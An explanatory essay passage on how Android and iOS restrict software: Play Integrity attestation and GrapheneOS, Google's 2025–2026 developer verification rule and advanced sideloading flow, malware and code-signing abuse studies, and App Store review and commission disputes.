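Google says in *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* that it cannot assure the security, privacy or compatibility of an uncertified device, or rule out that the device is relaying requests from a simulated copy of Android. It adds that proof from the hardware is harder for attackers to fake, faster for apps and more private for users. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* lists further signals that can help app developers spot malware, automated traffic and phones involved in earlier abuse.

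Simulated phones are a problem for banks. In December 2020 IBM's security researchers described a gang that had used about 20 phone simulators to imitate more than 16,000 customers' phones and steal millions of dollars within days.

GrapheneOS's developers do not object to attestation itself. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* points out that Android already has a standard way for a phone's hardware to prove which system it started and whose key signed it. A bank could use this to accept the keys of both Google-certified systems and GrapheneOS, without asking Google. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes the developers calling Google's safety standard a "phony security check" that lets through phones with more than ten years of missing updates.

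The rule for older phones supports part of that charge, because Google's strongest level can accept a phone with known, unfixed flaws and reject an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone. Certification instead shows a bank that a company with a contract with Google stands behind the software. This spares banks from having to decide which independent systems to trust and keep that list current. It also gives Google influence over competitors to the Android systems it licenses, and Google blocks contactless payments through its own Google Wallet on GrapheneOS.

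According to *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), users of the Dutch bank's app reported that from mid-October 2026 it sometimes blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service, on systems without Google's certification. The app still opened and showed accounts. The evidence is users' posts and the replies they say they received.

The article's Chinese edition, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), summarises one of those replies, in which Wero's operator argued that Android's attestation can verify a key held in secure hardware but not the app or the running system. This understates the standard method, because its proof also identifies the system and the app that requested it. Users of two other banks, Triodos and N26, reported that Wero payments worked on GrapheneOS, so Wero itself did not make the block unavoidable.

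Revolut, an online bank, has had a longer dispute with GrapheneOS. Horne (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that GrapheneOS's developers accused Revolut of checking specifically for their system while still supporting Android 9, released in 2018. Revolut did not comment on the allegation but said it fully supports Android and iOS.

Owners have few remedies. The forum guide *App compatibility with GrapheneOS* suggests writing to an app's developers to ask them to accept GrapheneOS's keys. Some hobbyists get past Play Integrity with attestation keys leaked from certified phones, but GrapheneOS's developers refuse to do this because each improvement to the check would break the workaround. Many European users can pay in shops with other apps, but users in North America, about 35% of the GrapheneOS total, have far fewer options.

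The lockout that Ross Anderson feared from Palladium has come later than he expected and mostly on phones instead of PCs. So far it affects some apps, and payments at some banks.

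## 2008 to 2026: how Android moved from free installation to registered developers

Android began with far fewer restrictions on apps than the iPhone. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008 with a store called Android Market. Developers paid a one-time $25 fee, described their app and published it without Google inspecting it first. Google compared the arrangement to YouTube. Owners could also install apps from anywhere else after ticking the "Unknown sources" box in the settings.

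Android apps carried signatures from the start, but developers made their own keys and no authority certified those keys. Android used the signature to check that an update and the installed version had the same signer, without identifying that signer. This suited hobbyists and people with reasons to stay anonymous.

The carrier AT&T was the first company to take the choice away, though not because of an attack. Its early Android phones, from 2010, came without the "Unknown sources" box. AT&T relented in May 2011, when customers wanted to use Amazon's new app store.

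### DroidDream and Bouncer

In March 2011 a Reddit user noticed familiar apps on Android Market under the wrong publisher's name. Somebody had copied legitimate apps, added malicious code and republished them. When an owner opened one, the code used known flaws in Android to take full control of the phone, sent the phone's identity numbers to a server and installed a second program that could download more programs. The security company Lookout named the malware DroidDream because the second program worked between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. Google found 58 malicious apps, which people had downloaded to about 260,000 phones.

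Google withdrew the apps, deleted them remotely from phones and sent out a tool that undid the damage. It could not repair the flaws the same way, because phone makers and carriers decided when each model received the newer versions of Android that had already fixed them.

In February 2012 Google disclosed that it had been scanning its app store with a system code-named Bouncer. Bouncer compared each new app with known malware, then ran it on a simulated phone on Google's servers to check for harmful behaviour. It also examined new developer accounts to keep banned developers from returning. Google reported 40% fewer potentially malicious downloads in the second half of 2011 than in the first.

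That June two security researchers, Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller, showed how to fool it. They submitted apps that reported on the system running them, and found that the simulated phones all used the same owner's account and held the same two pictures, one of a cat and one of Lady Gaga. A malicious app could check for these and do nothing harmful until it ran on a real phone. In 2015 Google said that human reviewers had also begun checking apps before publication.

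### Scanning apps from any source

Bouncer did not check apps from outside the store. Android 4.2, released in November 2012, added a check called Verify Apps. When an owner installed an app from any source, the phone sent Google identifying details, including a hash, and Google could have the phone warn the owner or block the installation. In a test the next month, Xuxian Jiang of North Carolina State University found that Verify Apps caught 193 of 1,260 known malicious samples, about 15%.

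In 2013 Google moved Verify Apps, its app scanner, into Google Play services, a bundle of software that Google updates directly. Scanning, at least, no longer depended on updates from phone makers, the obstacle Google had met with DroidDream. From 2014 Verify Apps also rechecked apps already on the phone, and in 2017 Google renamed it Play Protect.

Play Protect works like antivirus software, and owners can switch it off. But it comes with the phone, and Google alone decides what it blocks.

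In 2017, Android 8 replaced the "Unknown sources" box with a separate permission for each app that might install others, so an owner could let a browser install apps without letting a messaging app do the same. Criminals could still evade scanning by producing a new version of a malicious app that Google had never seen. In October 2023 Google began offering to analyse the code of unfamiliar apps during installation, starting in India.

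### Scammers who talk the owner through it

All these measures depended on owners heeding a warning. In Singapore, criminals got people to ignore such warnings. A victim answered a Facebook advertisement for home cleaning or cheap seafood, and the seller sent a link to an app for placing the order. The app requested access to Android's accessibility service, which helps people with disabilities by letting an app read the screen and press buttons. The criminals used this access to learn the victim's bank password and move the money.

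Singapore's police counted 1,899 scams involving malicious apps in 2023, with losses of at least S$34.1 million, or about S$18,000 per scam. That was about 5% of the S$651.8 million that people in Singapore lost to scams of all kinds that year.

Banks acted before Google did. In August 2023 the Singaporean bank OCBC blocked its app from opening on phones with apps that came from unofficial sources and had risky permissions. Some customers complained that OCBC's app had flagged harmless apps.

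In February 2024 Google began a trial with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency in which Play Protect blocked certain sideloaded apps outright. It applied when an app met both of two conditions:

- The owner had obtained it through a browser, a messaging app or a file manager.
- It requested permission to receive text messages, read text messages, read notifications or use the accessibility service.

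The first three permissions can expose the one-time codes that banks send, and the fourth can give a criminal control of the phone. Google said that more than 95% of installations of the main fraud programs using these permissions came by those routes. The rule applied regardless of who had written the app, so it also stopped honest developers from offering, for example, a text-messaging app on a website. Google extended the trial to other countries later that year, including Thailand, India and Brazil.

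A scammer on the phone could still tell a victim to turn off Play Protect. In May 2025 Google announced that Android would block this during calls with anyone not in the user's contacts. The newest version would also block a first sideloaded installation during such calls.

### Registering a name and a key

On 25 August 2025 Google announced that it would identify the people who made apps, as well as judging the apps themselves. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared developer verification to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Verification would tell Google who the developer was but would not include a review of the app. Frey cited recent attacks on people's financial data and a Google analysis that found over 50 times more malware from internet sideloading than on Google Play, the successor to Android Market. Google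 later put the figure for sideloaded sources at over 90 times.

In *Android developer verification* (2025), Matthew Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, describes a typical scam in Southeast Asia. A caller says that the victim's bank account is compromised and that a "verification app" will secure it, then coaches the victim to ignore the warnings. Once installed, the app reads the bank's codes from the phone's notifications. Google can block the app once it finds it, but the criminals can immediately produce another under a new name and key. Forsythe argues that this will be much harder if they need a real identity each time they start again.

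The announcement included endorsements from Brazil's federation of banks and from ministries in Indonesia and Thailand. The visible demand came from these banks and governments, whereas Zittrain had expected frightened buyers to drive such changes. Google's *Frequently asked questions* does cite research in which users said they felt safer when an app had a verified author, but gives no details.

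Suppose that a developer wants to offer a birdwatching app to the public from a website. The full procedure has four steps.

1. The developer opens an account in Google's Android Developer Console, pays $25, and supplies a legal name and address, contact details and a government identity document. According to Google's *Early access to Android developer verification*, an organisation also needs an official document, a verified website and a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain.
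2. The developer enters the app's package name, the unique label by which Android recognises it, such as "org.example.birds".
3. The developer enters the fingerprint of the app's signing certificate, which is a hash that identifies the key.
4. If the name is already in use, the developer must prove control of the key. The console supplies a short piece of text, and the developer puts it in a copy of the app, signs the copy with the private key and uploads it.

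When somebody installs an app, Android Developer Verifier, a Google program on the phone, checks whether a verified developer has registered it. The requirement covers Google-certified devices that run Android 7 or later. Google delivers the checks itself, so they reach phones whose makers stopped sending updates years ago.

According to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*, when two developers use the same package name, the one whose key accounts for more than half of known installations may register it. The other must choose a new name or apply for an exception. If no one has a majority, any developer whose key has at least 50 installations may register the name. If no key has 50, the first developer to apply gets it.

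Google made several exceptions. Employers can install unregistered apps on phones they manage. The checks also will not run on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, because US law bars Google from dealing with developers there. Those developers still cannot register, so their users abroad will face the same obstacles as users of any other unregistered app.

Students and hobbyists can open a free "limited distribution" account. Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices* explains that the developer shares the app through a link or QR code and each recipient must agree on the phone. Google first allowed 20 devices per account and later raised the cap to 50. These accounts need no government identity document, but they need a Google payments profile with a legal name and address.

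### Why the advanced flow takes a day

Under Google's first plan, the only general way for owners to install an app from an unregistered developer was the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a programmers' tool that sends apps to a phone by typed commands, usually from a computer. Forsythe (2025), in *Let's talk security*, assured critics that sideloading "is not going away". This was true in the sense that users could still install verified developers' apps from outside the official store. But critics were worried about installing apps without Google's permission, which would generally be possible only through ADB.

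In November 2025 Google promised an easier route, which it calls the advanced flow. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) set out the steps in March 2026, and the feature began reaching phones before the end of September 2026.

1. The owner turns on developer mode, which involves tapping the phone's build number seven times, and selects the option to allow apps from unverified developers.
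2. The owner confirms that nobody is coaching him or her through the change.
3. The owner restarts the phone and unlocks it again.
4. After 24 hours, the owner returns to the setting and confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The owner allows such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each installation still brings a warning, which the owner can dismiss by choosing "Install anyway".

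The sequence targets phone scams in which a caller claims that the victim's account is being emptied. The caller has to keep the victim frightened and on the line, and can explain away an ordinary warning as soon as it appears. The restart ends the call and any remote session through which the caller is watching the screen. The wait then gives the victim a day to call the bank or tell a relative. It also makes the caller's story hard to sustain, since a real emergency could not wait a day.

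A delay does less against slower scams, in which a false investment adviser or romantic partner may cultivate a victim for weeks and can easily ask for one more day. The question about coaching depends on an honest answer from a victim who has been told what to say. Criminals might also avoid the flow by registering with a stolen or borrowed identity. Kaspersky found Google Play developer accounts on sale for roughly $60 to $200 in early 2023, before Google began its current identity checks there. Those checks presumably raised the price, but Google has not published figures showing by how much.

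Google relied on a 2025 Global Anti-Scam Alliance report, which estimated that consumers worldwide had lost $442 billion to scams in a year. That total covers all scams, including many that involve no app. Singapore's 5% is a better guide to the share that app restrictions could affect, though it comes from one country and one year.

If an owner chooses the flow's seven-day option, unregistered apps cannot receive ordinary updates, including security fixes, after it expires. The same applies to unregistered apps installed before the rule takes effect. An owner can keep updating them through ADB or leave the setting on permanently, but with the setting on, the waiting period no longer protects against later scam calls. Google says that owners may switch developer mode off afterwards, since some banking apps do not run while it is on.

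### What the first stage covers

Google changed the scope of the first stage between announcing the rule and enforcing it, so reports have differed. In August 2025 Frey wrote that from September 2026 any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand would have to come from a verified developer. The company repeated that plan in March 2026.

In June, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) said that enforcement would begin with installations from seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and those of Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. An FAQ answer added in July said the requirement "won't apply to your app yet" if users sideload the app or get it from any other store. On 29 September, the day before the rule took effect, Google corrected its March post to limit the first stage to participating stores.

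The first stage therefore does not cover all sideloaded apps. Some of the confusion comes from Google's guide to limited accounts, which kept an older statement that users in the four countries would no longer be able to install unregistered apps. News reports such as *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) also described the rule and the advanced flow together, which could suggest that every unregistered app already needed the 24-hour wait.

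This limit makes the first stage a weak test of the policy. Most developers on Google Play had already verified their identities, and Google had registered over 99% of their apps automatically. Victims download the fake "verification app" in Forsythe's example directly, and the rule did not yet cover direct downloads. Play Protect's permission-based block remained the main obstacle to the app.

The worldwide stage starts in January 2027 with the same seven distributors. Google says it will extend the checks to all sources of apps "over several months" (quoted in Simons 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installations worldwide, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec 2026). Because that figure counts installations, a messaging app with a billion users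 affects it far more than thousands of small projects do. It suggests that few owners will notice the change, but it doesn't measure how many developers have declined to register.

### F-Droid and Keep Android Open

Many of those small projects depend on F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps. Its volunteers usually build each app from the published source code and often sign it with F-Droid's own key. In September 2025 F-Droid said the rule would end the project in its existing form. It said it could not require its developers to register with Google, and could not register the apps itself because claiming the package names would in effect seize exclusive rights to distribute other people's work. TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* reported that Marc Prud'hommeaux, an F-Droid board member, called the requirement a "choke point".

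Under Google's rules, if an app is on both Google Play and F-Droid with the same package name but different signing keys, the Play version will usually have the majority of installations and therefore the right to the name. The developer may add other keys, but needs F-Droid's cooperation to prove control of F-Droid's key.

Google has eased parts of this. It published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores and built tools that let a store register an app for a developer who agrees. Neither helps developers who do not want a relationship with Google, and F-Droid's users will need the advanced flow or ADB to install those developers' apps. The F-Droid project has continued, and *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a completely rewritten version of its app.

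The campaign Keep Android Open argues that people bought Android phones on the understanding that they could install what they liked, and that Google is changing the terms afterwards. It adds that Play Protect already scans for malware without knowing who wrote an app, and that malware authors can register while dissidents and journalists who need anonymity often cannot. Google has complied with authoritarian governments' demands to remove apps, and such governments could also demand information from a register of developers. Zittrain saw a similar danger in a "license to code".

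Some of the campaign's statements are exaggerated. Its website said in August 2026 that Google would block every unregistered developer's app on every device "with no opt-out", though Google had described the advanced flow five months earlier and the same page criticised it at length. The campaign argues more convincingly that Google supplies the flow through software it can update at any time, so it could lengthen the wait or remove the option without the device owner's agreement. Google's changes since 2025 have mostly loosened the scheme, but Apple withdrew its simpler overrides on the Mac one at a time.

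On anonymity, Google says that it must weigh developers' privacy against users' safety, and that developers who will not identify themselves can still reach owners who have turned on the advanced flow. This leaves anonymous developers with a much smaller audience. A campaigner who wanted to send a protest app to strangers would have to ask each of them to wait until the next day. In an Android Authority poll that Keverenge cites, 82% of respondents called the flow overkill or said it made Android less open. The site's readers are enthusiasts, the group the rule inconveniences most, and they are probably also the hardest for phone scammers to fool.

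Critics also question Google's motive, since the plan followed its defeat in Epic Games' antitrust case over Android app stores. *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes the developers of LineageOS, a version of Android maintained by volunteers, who wrote that "both things can be true at once", meaning that the fraud is real and control over developers is a convenient side effect. The events fit that view. Google cited a documented crime and, when critics objected, added a bypass designed with that crime in mind. But it also chose to require honest developers everywhere to register with it, even though the Singapore trial had shown that it could block risky apps by their permissions and source.

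The rule does not apply to LineageOS because it does not include Google's services, which contain the verifier. Owners who want to install apps without Google's involvement could switch to it, but like GrapheneOS users, they would risk being refused by banks that require Google's device check.

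## What the restrictions did to malware and fraud

Google defended developer verification by saying that sideloaded sources carried over 50 times more malware than Google Play, and later over 90 times. Microsoft, Apple and outside researchers have published similar comparisons. Most show less malware on restricted systems, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what is counted. Makers tended to introduce several controls at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

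### Infection rates on Windows

Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which comes with Windows updates, removes common malware from hundreds of millions of PCs. Microsoft reported that in the second quarter of 2013 the tool cleaned 9.1 of every 1,000 Windows XP PCs it checked, compared with 5.5 for Vista, 4.9 for Windows 7 and 1.6 for Windows 8.

Each newer version had more restrictions, but it also differed in other ways. Windows 8 had built-in antivirus software and had been on sale for only eight months, so its PCs had had little time to become infected. The gap between XP and Windows 7 is harder to explain by such differences, because Microsoft's security software encountered malware about as often on both, yet the tool cleaned XP machines almost twice as often.

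The comparison between 32-bit and 64-bit Windows 7 comes closer to isolating the effect of the kernel restrictions, because only the 64-bit version had PatchGuard and compulsory driver signing. In 2010 the tool cleaned about 4 in every 1,000 PCs running the 32-bit version and 2.5 in every 1,000 running the 64-bit one. Microsoft cautioned that 64-bit Windows then appealed to more technically skilled people, who may have taken fewer risks. The tool also removed only the malware that Microsoft had programmed it to recognise, so it would not have counted a rootkit that evaded detection.

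### Signed malware

Criminals wanted signatures because Windows shows a milder warning for signed programs and some antivirus products trust them more. In *Certified PUP*, Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) examined 356,000 suspicious Windows files from 2006 to early 2015, about 142,000 of them signed. They separated malware, such as trojans, from "potentially unwanted programs", such as adware and installers that add extra software. Only 5% to 12% of the signed files were malware.

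Certificate authorities charged $60 to $500 a year for a certificate and checked the buyer's identity. Among the signed files, 99.8% of the unwanted programs had a certificate from one of these authorities, compared with 37% of the malware. The checks seem to have deterred some malware writers, but they did not stop companies willing to register. One adware operation, OutBrowse, obtained 97 certificates from five authorities through 40 companies in six countries.

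In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras investigated how malware came to be signed. They narrowed records from Symantec's antivirus software on 10.9 million computers to 153,853 signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325. That number is a minimum because the test was strict.

Of the 325 files, 189 had proper signatures. The researchers judged that criminals had probably stolen 72 of the certificates used to sign malware. Certificate authorities had issued another 27 to people impersonating real companies, often firms that wrote no software and so had no reason to watch for certificates in their names. One virus got signed without a stolen certificate by infecting programmers' computers and inserting itself into the software they were building, which they then signed as usual. From 180 such computers, its variants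 could reach 93,016 machines.

The other 136 signatures were malformed, mostly because somebody had copied them from legitimate programs. A proper check rejects a copied signature, but 34 antivirus products did not check signatures properly. When the researchers copied signatures onto known malware, these products could miss files they had previously detected.

A criminal who could not pass the identity check could pay somebody else to do it. In *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise*, research for a security company, Barysevich (2018) identified four well-known sellers of certificates. The cheapest certificate cost $299. One that had passed stricter identity checks and already had a good reputation with SmartScreen, Microsoft's filter for suspicious downloads, cost $1,599. According to *P wave of malicious code signing*, some sellers tested their certificates by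 signing harmless programs and submitting them to online malware scanners, long before any buyer used the certificates in an attack.

Industry rules adopted in 2016 require a certificate authority to investigate promptly and revoke a certificate used to sign malware, according to *Issued for Abuse* (2018). Yet *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that authorities had revoked only about 18% of 11,797 certificates used to sign malware. Kotzias and colleagues had found 17% in 2015. The samples differ, and the newer one includes many old certificates, while authorities have concentrated on revoking those issued since 2019. Still, about 91,000 of the malware files passed Microsoft's signature check when the researchers ran it.

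Malware's signature can stay valid even after the certificate behind it is revoked. An independent service can timestamp a signature to prove when it was made, which allows old software to keep working after its certificate expires. Suppose a thief steals a key on 1 March and signs malware on 10 March, and the certificate authority learns of the theft and sets the revocation date to 1 April. Windows will still accept the malware, because its timestamp is earlier than the revocation date. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found authorities setting revocation dates too late in this way. An authority can avoid this by setting the date to the day it issued the certificate, but that also invalidates every honest program the owner ever signed with it.

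Zhao and colleagues counted four times as many files signed with recognised authorities' certificates from 2017 to 2023 as in the previous seven years. They suggest that attackers moved to this more expensive method after 2012 because Windows had become better at checking signatures. Most of the files came from one security company, so some of the growth may reflect changes in what that company collected.

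### How much more dangerous is sideloading?

Google's earlier reports measured the danger of outside apps by counting affected phones. In 2015, no more than 0.15% of users got malicious code through Google Play, compared with 0.5% of all Android users, according to Engadget's *Android security report shows why you should stick to Google Play* (2016). Google said that in 2017, phones using only its store were nine times less likely to get a harmful app than other phones. In 2018, it found harmful apps on 0.08% of phones that used only its store, and eight times as often on phones that also installed apps from elsewhere. That is about 8 phones in 10,000 compared with 64.

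The newer figures count malware among apps instead of counting phones. A phone with 60 apps from Google Play and one from a website belongs to the riskier group in the older figures, but only that one app does in the newer ones. The jump from eight to 50 or 90 therefore does not show that sideloading became that much more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate* attributes the 90-fold figure to an internal analysis, so outsiders cannot check how Google defined malware or which sources it included.

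Changes in what counts as malware can also change the measured rate. Trend Micro's *Android Security* reported that malware in Google Play rose 100% in 2018, driven by click-fraud apps, which secretly click on advertisements to earn money. Google had just begun to classify these apps as malware. Without them, by Google's count, the rate fell by 31%.

Most harmful installations can come from the official store even when apps from elsewhere are much riskier. Suppose that Android owners install apps a million times, with 990,000 installations from the store and 10,000 from other sources. If one in 1,000 of the store's installations is harmful and one in 20 of the others is, which is 50 times the store's rate, the store accounts for 990 harmful installations and the other sources for 500. The other sources would account for more only if their rate were over 99 times the store's, because the store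 handles 99 times as many installations.

The largest independent study, *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), found something similar. It used records from 12 million Android phones between June and September 2019. The phones belonged to customers of the security company NortonLifeLock who had agreed to share data, and North America, Europe and Japan were overrepresented. The study counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it, so its figures include adware as well as malware.

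| How the app reached the phone | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of distinct app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Restored from a backup or old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Installed manually from a file | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Installed by phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

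Google Play had one of the lowest rates of unwanted apps but still supplied two-thirds of them. In the table, manual installation is four times as risky as Google Play if each app file counts once, however many people install it, and roughly 20 times as risky if every installation counts. Manual installation's share of unwanted installations was 15 times its share of all installations, while Google Play's was about three-quarters of its share. Some people may have wanted the app that the antivirus products flagged, such as a modified version of a paid program.

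Software from phone makers and carriers (the last row of the table) installed more unwanted apps than came from backups, probably because advertisers paid for the installations. This software usually comes with the phone, and much of it had system privileges that stopped owners from removing it.

These results support the objection in Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) that Google's new rules do not address malware in its own store. They do not settle the matter, because the study counts an annoying advertisement the same as a program that empties a bank account. Singapore's victims got their malicious apps from links, so installing apps directly may well be a bigger problem for theft than for unwanted apps in general.

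Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* says that Android devices had 15 to 47 times more malware infections than iPhones over four years. Android had about three-quarters of the market, or roughly three phones for every iPhone, so if Apple's figure is a plain count of infections, the risk per phone was about 5 to 16 times higher on Android. That gap is still large, but Apple's restrictions also make infections harder to find, because an antivirus app on an iPhone cannot inspect other apps.

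### Apps that passed review

In 2013 researchers at Georgia Tech tested whether an iPhone app could change its behaviour after passing Apple's review. Their app, Jekyll, looked like a harmless news reader, but they had planted a security flaw in it and scattered fragments of code through the program. After Apple approved the app, they exploited the flaw remotely to run the fragments in a new order. The phone accepted them because Apple had signed every instruction.

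In its new form the app could post tweets, take photographs and send text messages without the owner's knowledge. The researchers withdrew it within minutes, and only their own phones installed it. Signals from the app suggested that Apple's reviewers had run it for only a few seconds. According to documents from Epic's lawsuit, reviews in 2016 averaged about 13 minutes for a new app and six for an update.

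A real attack in 2015 spread through legitimate developers. Programmers in China often downloaded Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, from local file-sharing sites because Apple's servers were slow. Somebody had posted altered copies, later named XcodeGhost, that added hidden code to every app they built. The programmers signed these apps with their own certificates, and Apple approved them. According to later internal Apple emails, the attack infected more than 2,500 apps, including the Chinese version of the messaging service WeChat, and affected about 128 million customers.

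Neither case involved a dishonest description of the app's price or purpose, as many App Store scams do. In 2021 The Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in the store and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. The antivirus company Avast found 204 "fleeceware" apps, which offer a free trial and then charge an excessive subscription. The 134 in the App Store had earned an estimated $365 million, and the 70 in Google Play about $38 million. Such apps contain no malware, so neither a scan nor a sandbox would stop them. Apple earned a commission on their subscriptions.

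*The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), Apple's own account of what it blocked, reports that reviewers examined more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million. They cited over 443,000 for privacy violations, over 371,000 for spam, copying or deception, and over 22,000 for hidden features. Apple gave no separate count for malware. The $2.2 billion in the title is mainly payments with stolen cards and false accounts, which any large online shop has to block, whether or not its customers can shop elsewhere.

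heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* compares these totals with 1.9 million rejections and $2 billion in 2024, and infers that the danger is increasing. Better detection could produce the same rise, as could the surge in submissions that Apple attributes to AI programming tools.

Apple's figures omit what customers lost to fraudulent apps that passed review. The closest figure is the number of apps, nearly 59,000, that Apple removed in 2025 because their developers had turned them to fraud after approval, for example by converting a puzzle or calculator app. Apple's power to remove apps after approval did limit the harm. In July 2026, three customers sued Apple over a fake cryptocurrency wallet in its store that had allegedly cost them nearly $2 million (Mendes, 2026, *Three customers sue Apple after fake wallet app wipes out their Bitcoin*).

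### Separating the controls

Comparing Android's app stores helps isolate the effect of review, because phones that use different stores have broadly the same sandbox and developers make their own signing keys whichever store they choose. Differences in the rate of unwanted apps therefore mostly reflect how well each store screens apps, and which developers and customers it attracts. In Kotzias and colleagues' phone data, 0.7% of the app files from Amazon's store were unwanted, compared with 0.6% from Google Play. The figure was 0.9% for the phone maker Vivo's store, 10.5% for the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% for Huawei's. Careful screening seems to work, even when a company other than the operating system's maker does it.

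XcodeGhost is the best evidence that the sandbox worked, because signing and review had both failed to stop it. The hidden code could send the phone's name and some identifiers to a server and show the owner a misleading prompt, but it could not read other apps' files. A comparable infection on an ordinary Windows PC could have read every document the user could open. Apple said it had no evidence that anyone had used the code maliciously.

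Infection counts don't capture this benefit. Kotzias and colleagues estimated that 10% to 24% of 12 million Android phones encountered an unwanted app in four months, depending on how many antivirus products had to flag an app for it to count. An earlier study had found malware or unwanted programs on 15% of one large company's Windows PCs over a similar period, and Kotzias and colleagues concluded that Android was no better protected. But most of the common families on Android were adware or advertising code, and only about 31,000 of the phones had ransomware. The sandbox's protection also depends on what owners allow. Singapore's scammers got past it by persuading people to grant access to the accessibility service.

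The evidence on identity checks is mixed. Among the 4.1 million signing keys in the phone study, 86% had signed no unwanted apps and 13% had signed only unwanted apps. This fits Google's argument that criminals rely on disposable identities, which registration would make more expensive. But one app maker in the study, iMobLife, spread its apps over at least six Google Play accounts under different names, so losing one would not affect the others. Criminals on Windows used stolen identities and front companies for the same purpose. Zhao and colleagues found no relation between a certificate's price and how often criminals abused it, which suggests that charging more would not help.

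Android's new rule is too recent to test. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that developers had registered millions of apps, but that figure measures compliance. Google has not yet shown whether fewer people in the first four countries are losing money to fraud.

Attackers have adapted to each control, and the next control has not always covered their new methods. Some reached phones through app developers' suppliers. Necro, the most common malware family on the Android phones, reached about 680,000 of them, partly through the popular scanning app CamScanner. CamScanner's developers said the code came from an advertising company's software that they had built into the app. Other attackers needed no app of their own, so they did not have to pass review. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO that governments have used against activists and reporters, exploited flaws in Apple's iMessage.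 Such flaws are expensive to find, so this method mostly threatens people whom someone will pay to spy on.

Ordinary criminals found it cheaper to persuade victims to send the money themselves. Most of Singapore's scam losses did not involve a malicious app. In 2024, when Google began blocking risky sideloaded apps there, total scam losses rose by roughly two-thirds, to about S$1.1 billion.

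## Who gained control, who lost it, and what the law gave back

In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its control of the App Store, and the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to decide how much that control benefited users. The evidence showed that phone malware mostly reaches people by deceiving them. A program may pose as a free copy of Microsoft Word, or a fake dating app may ask to see the owner's photos and then encrypt them for ransom. A sandbox cannot protect an owner who grants the request, but a reviewer sometimes can, by comparing the app with its description and asking why it needs those permissions. People who cannot judge software themselves therefore gain the most from the restrictions.

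In return, they and everyone else gave up decisions that PC owners still make. Apple and Google have used that power for security and for other purposes.

### The commission

For years Apple and Google kept 30% of what people paid for apps and for digital goods inside them, such as extra lives in a game. Both later cut this to 15% for small developers, and Apple also charges 15% on a subscription after its first year. Apple takes nothing from sales of physical goods.

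Gonzalez Rogers called the App Store's operating margins "extraordinarily high". Epic's expert put them above 75%, though Apple disputed how he had allocated its costs. She also found that Apple had never worked out how its commission rate related to the value of what developers received. On PCs, by contrast, anyone can open a store. Steam, the largest PC games store, took 30% until about the time Epic opened a rival in 2018 that charged 12%. Steam then lowered its rate to 20% for its best-selling games, and its average commission fell to 10.7%.

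Large developers had some bargaining power. Netflix and Spotify stopped selling subscriptions in their iPhone apps to avoid the commission. But Apple's "anti-steering" rule also barred apps from directing customers to lower prices on a website. Down Dog, a yoga app, offered cheaper subscriptions on its website. About 90% of its Android customers bought there, compared with only half of its iPhone customers, because the iPhone app could not direct them there.

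Small developers gained more from the stores, which gave them programming tools, a way to take payments and a ready audience. Most had no marketing budget. The judge expected them to stay in the App Store even if Apple allowed other stores, as small developers had done on PCs. But they depended on Apple's reviewers. Apple had about 500 people to review all submissions, and developers complained that the reviewers applied unclear rules inconsistently.

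The analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Platform Power Is Underrated* that developers put up with such terms because they go where the users are. He once recruited developers for Microsoft's Windows app store and found that even paying them made no difference, because the store had too few users. Thompson had argued for years that Apple's policies were unsustainable, but he now admits he was wrong and thinks Apple could charge even more without noticeably hurting iPhone sales. That is a problem for the economist Bruce Owen's argument that suppliers will keep offering flexibility as long as users value it, because buyers can hardly miss an app that nobody could afford to write.

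### Rejected rivals and security tools

Within months of opening the App Store in 2008, Apple rejected a podcast app because it duplicated a feature of iTunes, Apple's own media program. Apple began allowing podcast apps a year or so later without announcing the change. It later also refused to allow iPhone apps from Microsoft and Nvidia that streamed games from the companies' servers, so both had to use the web browser instead.

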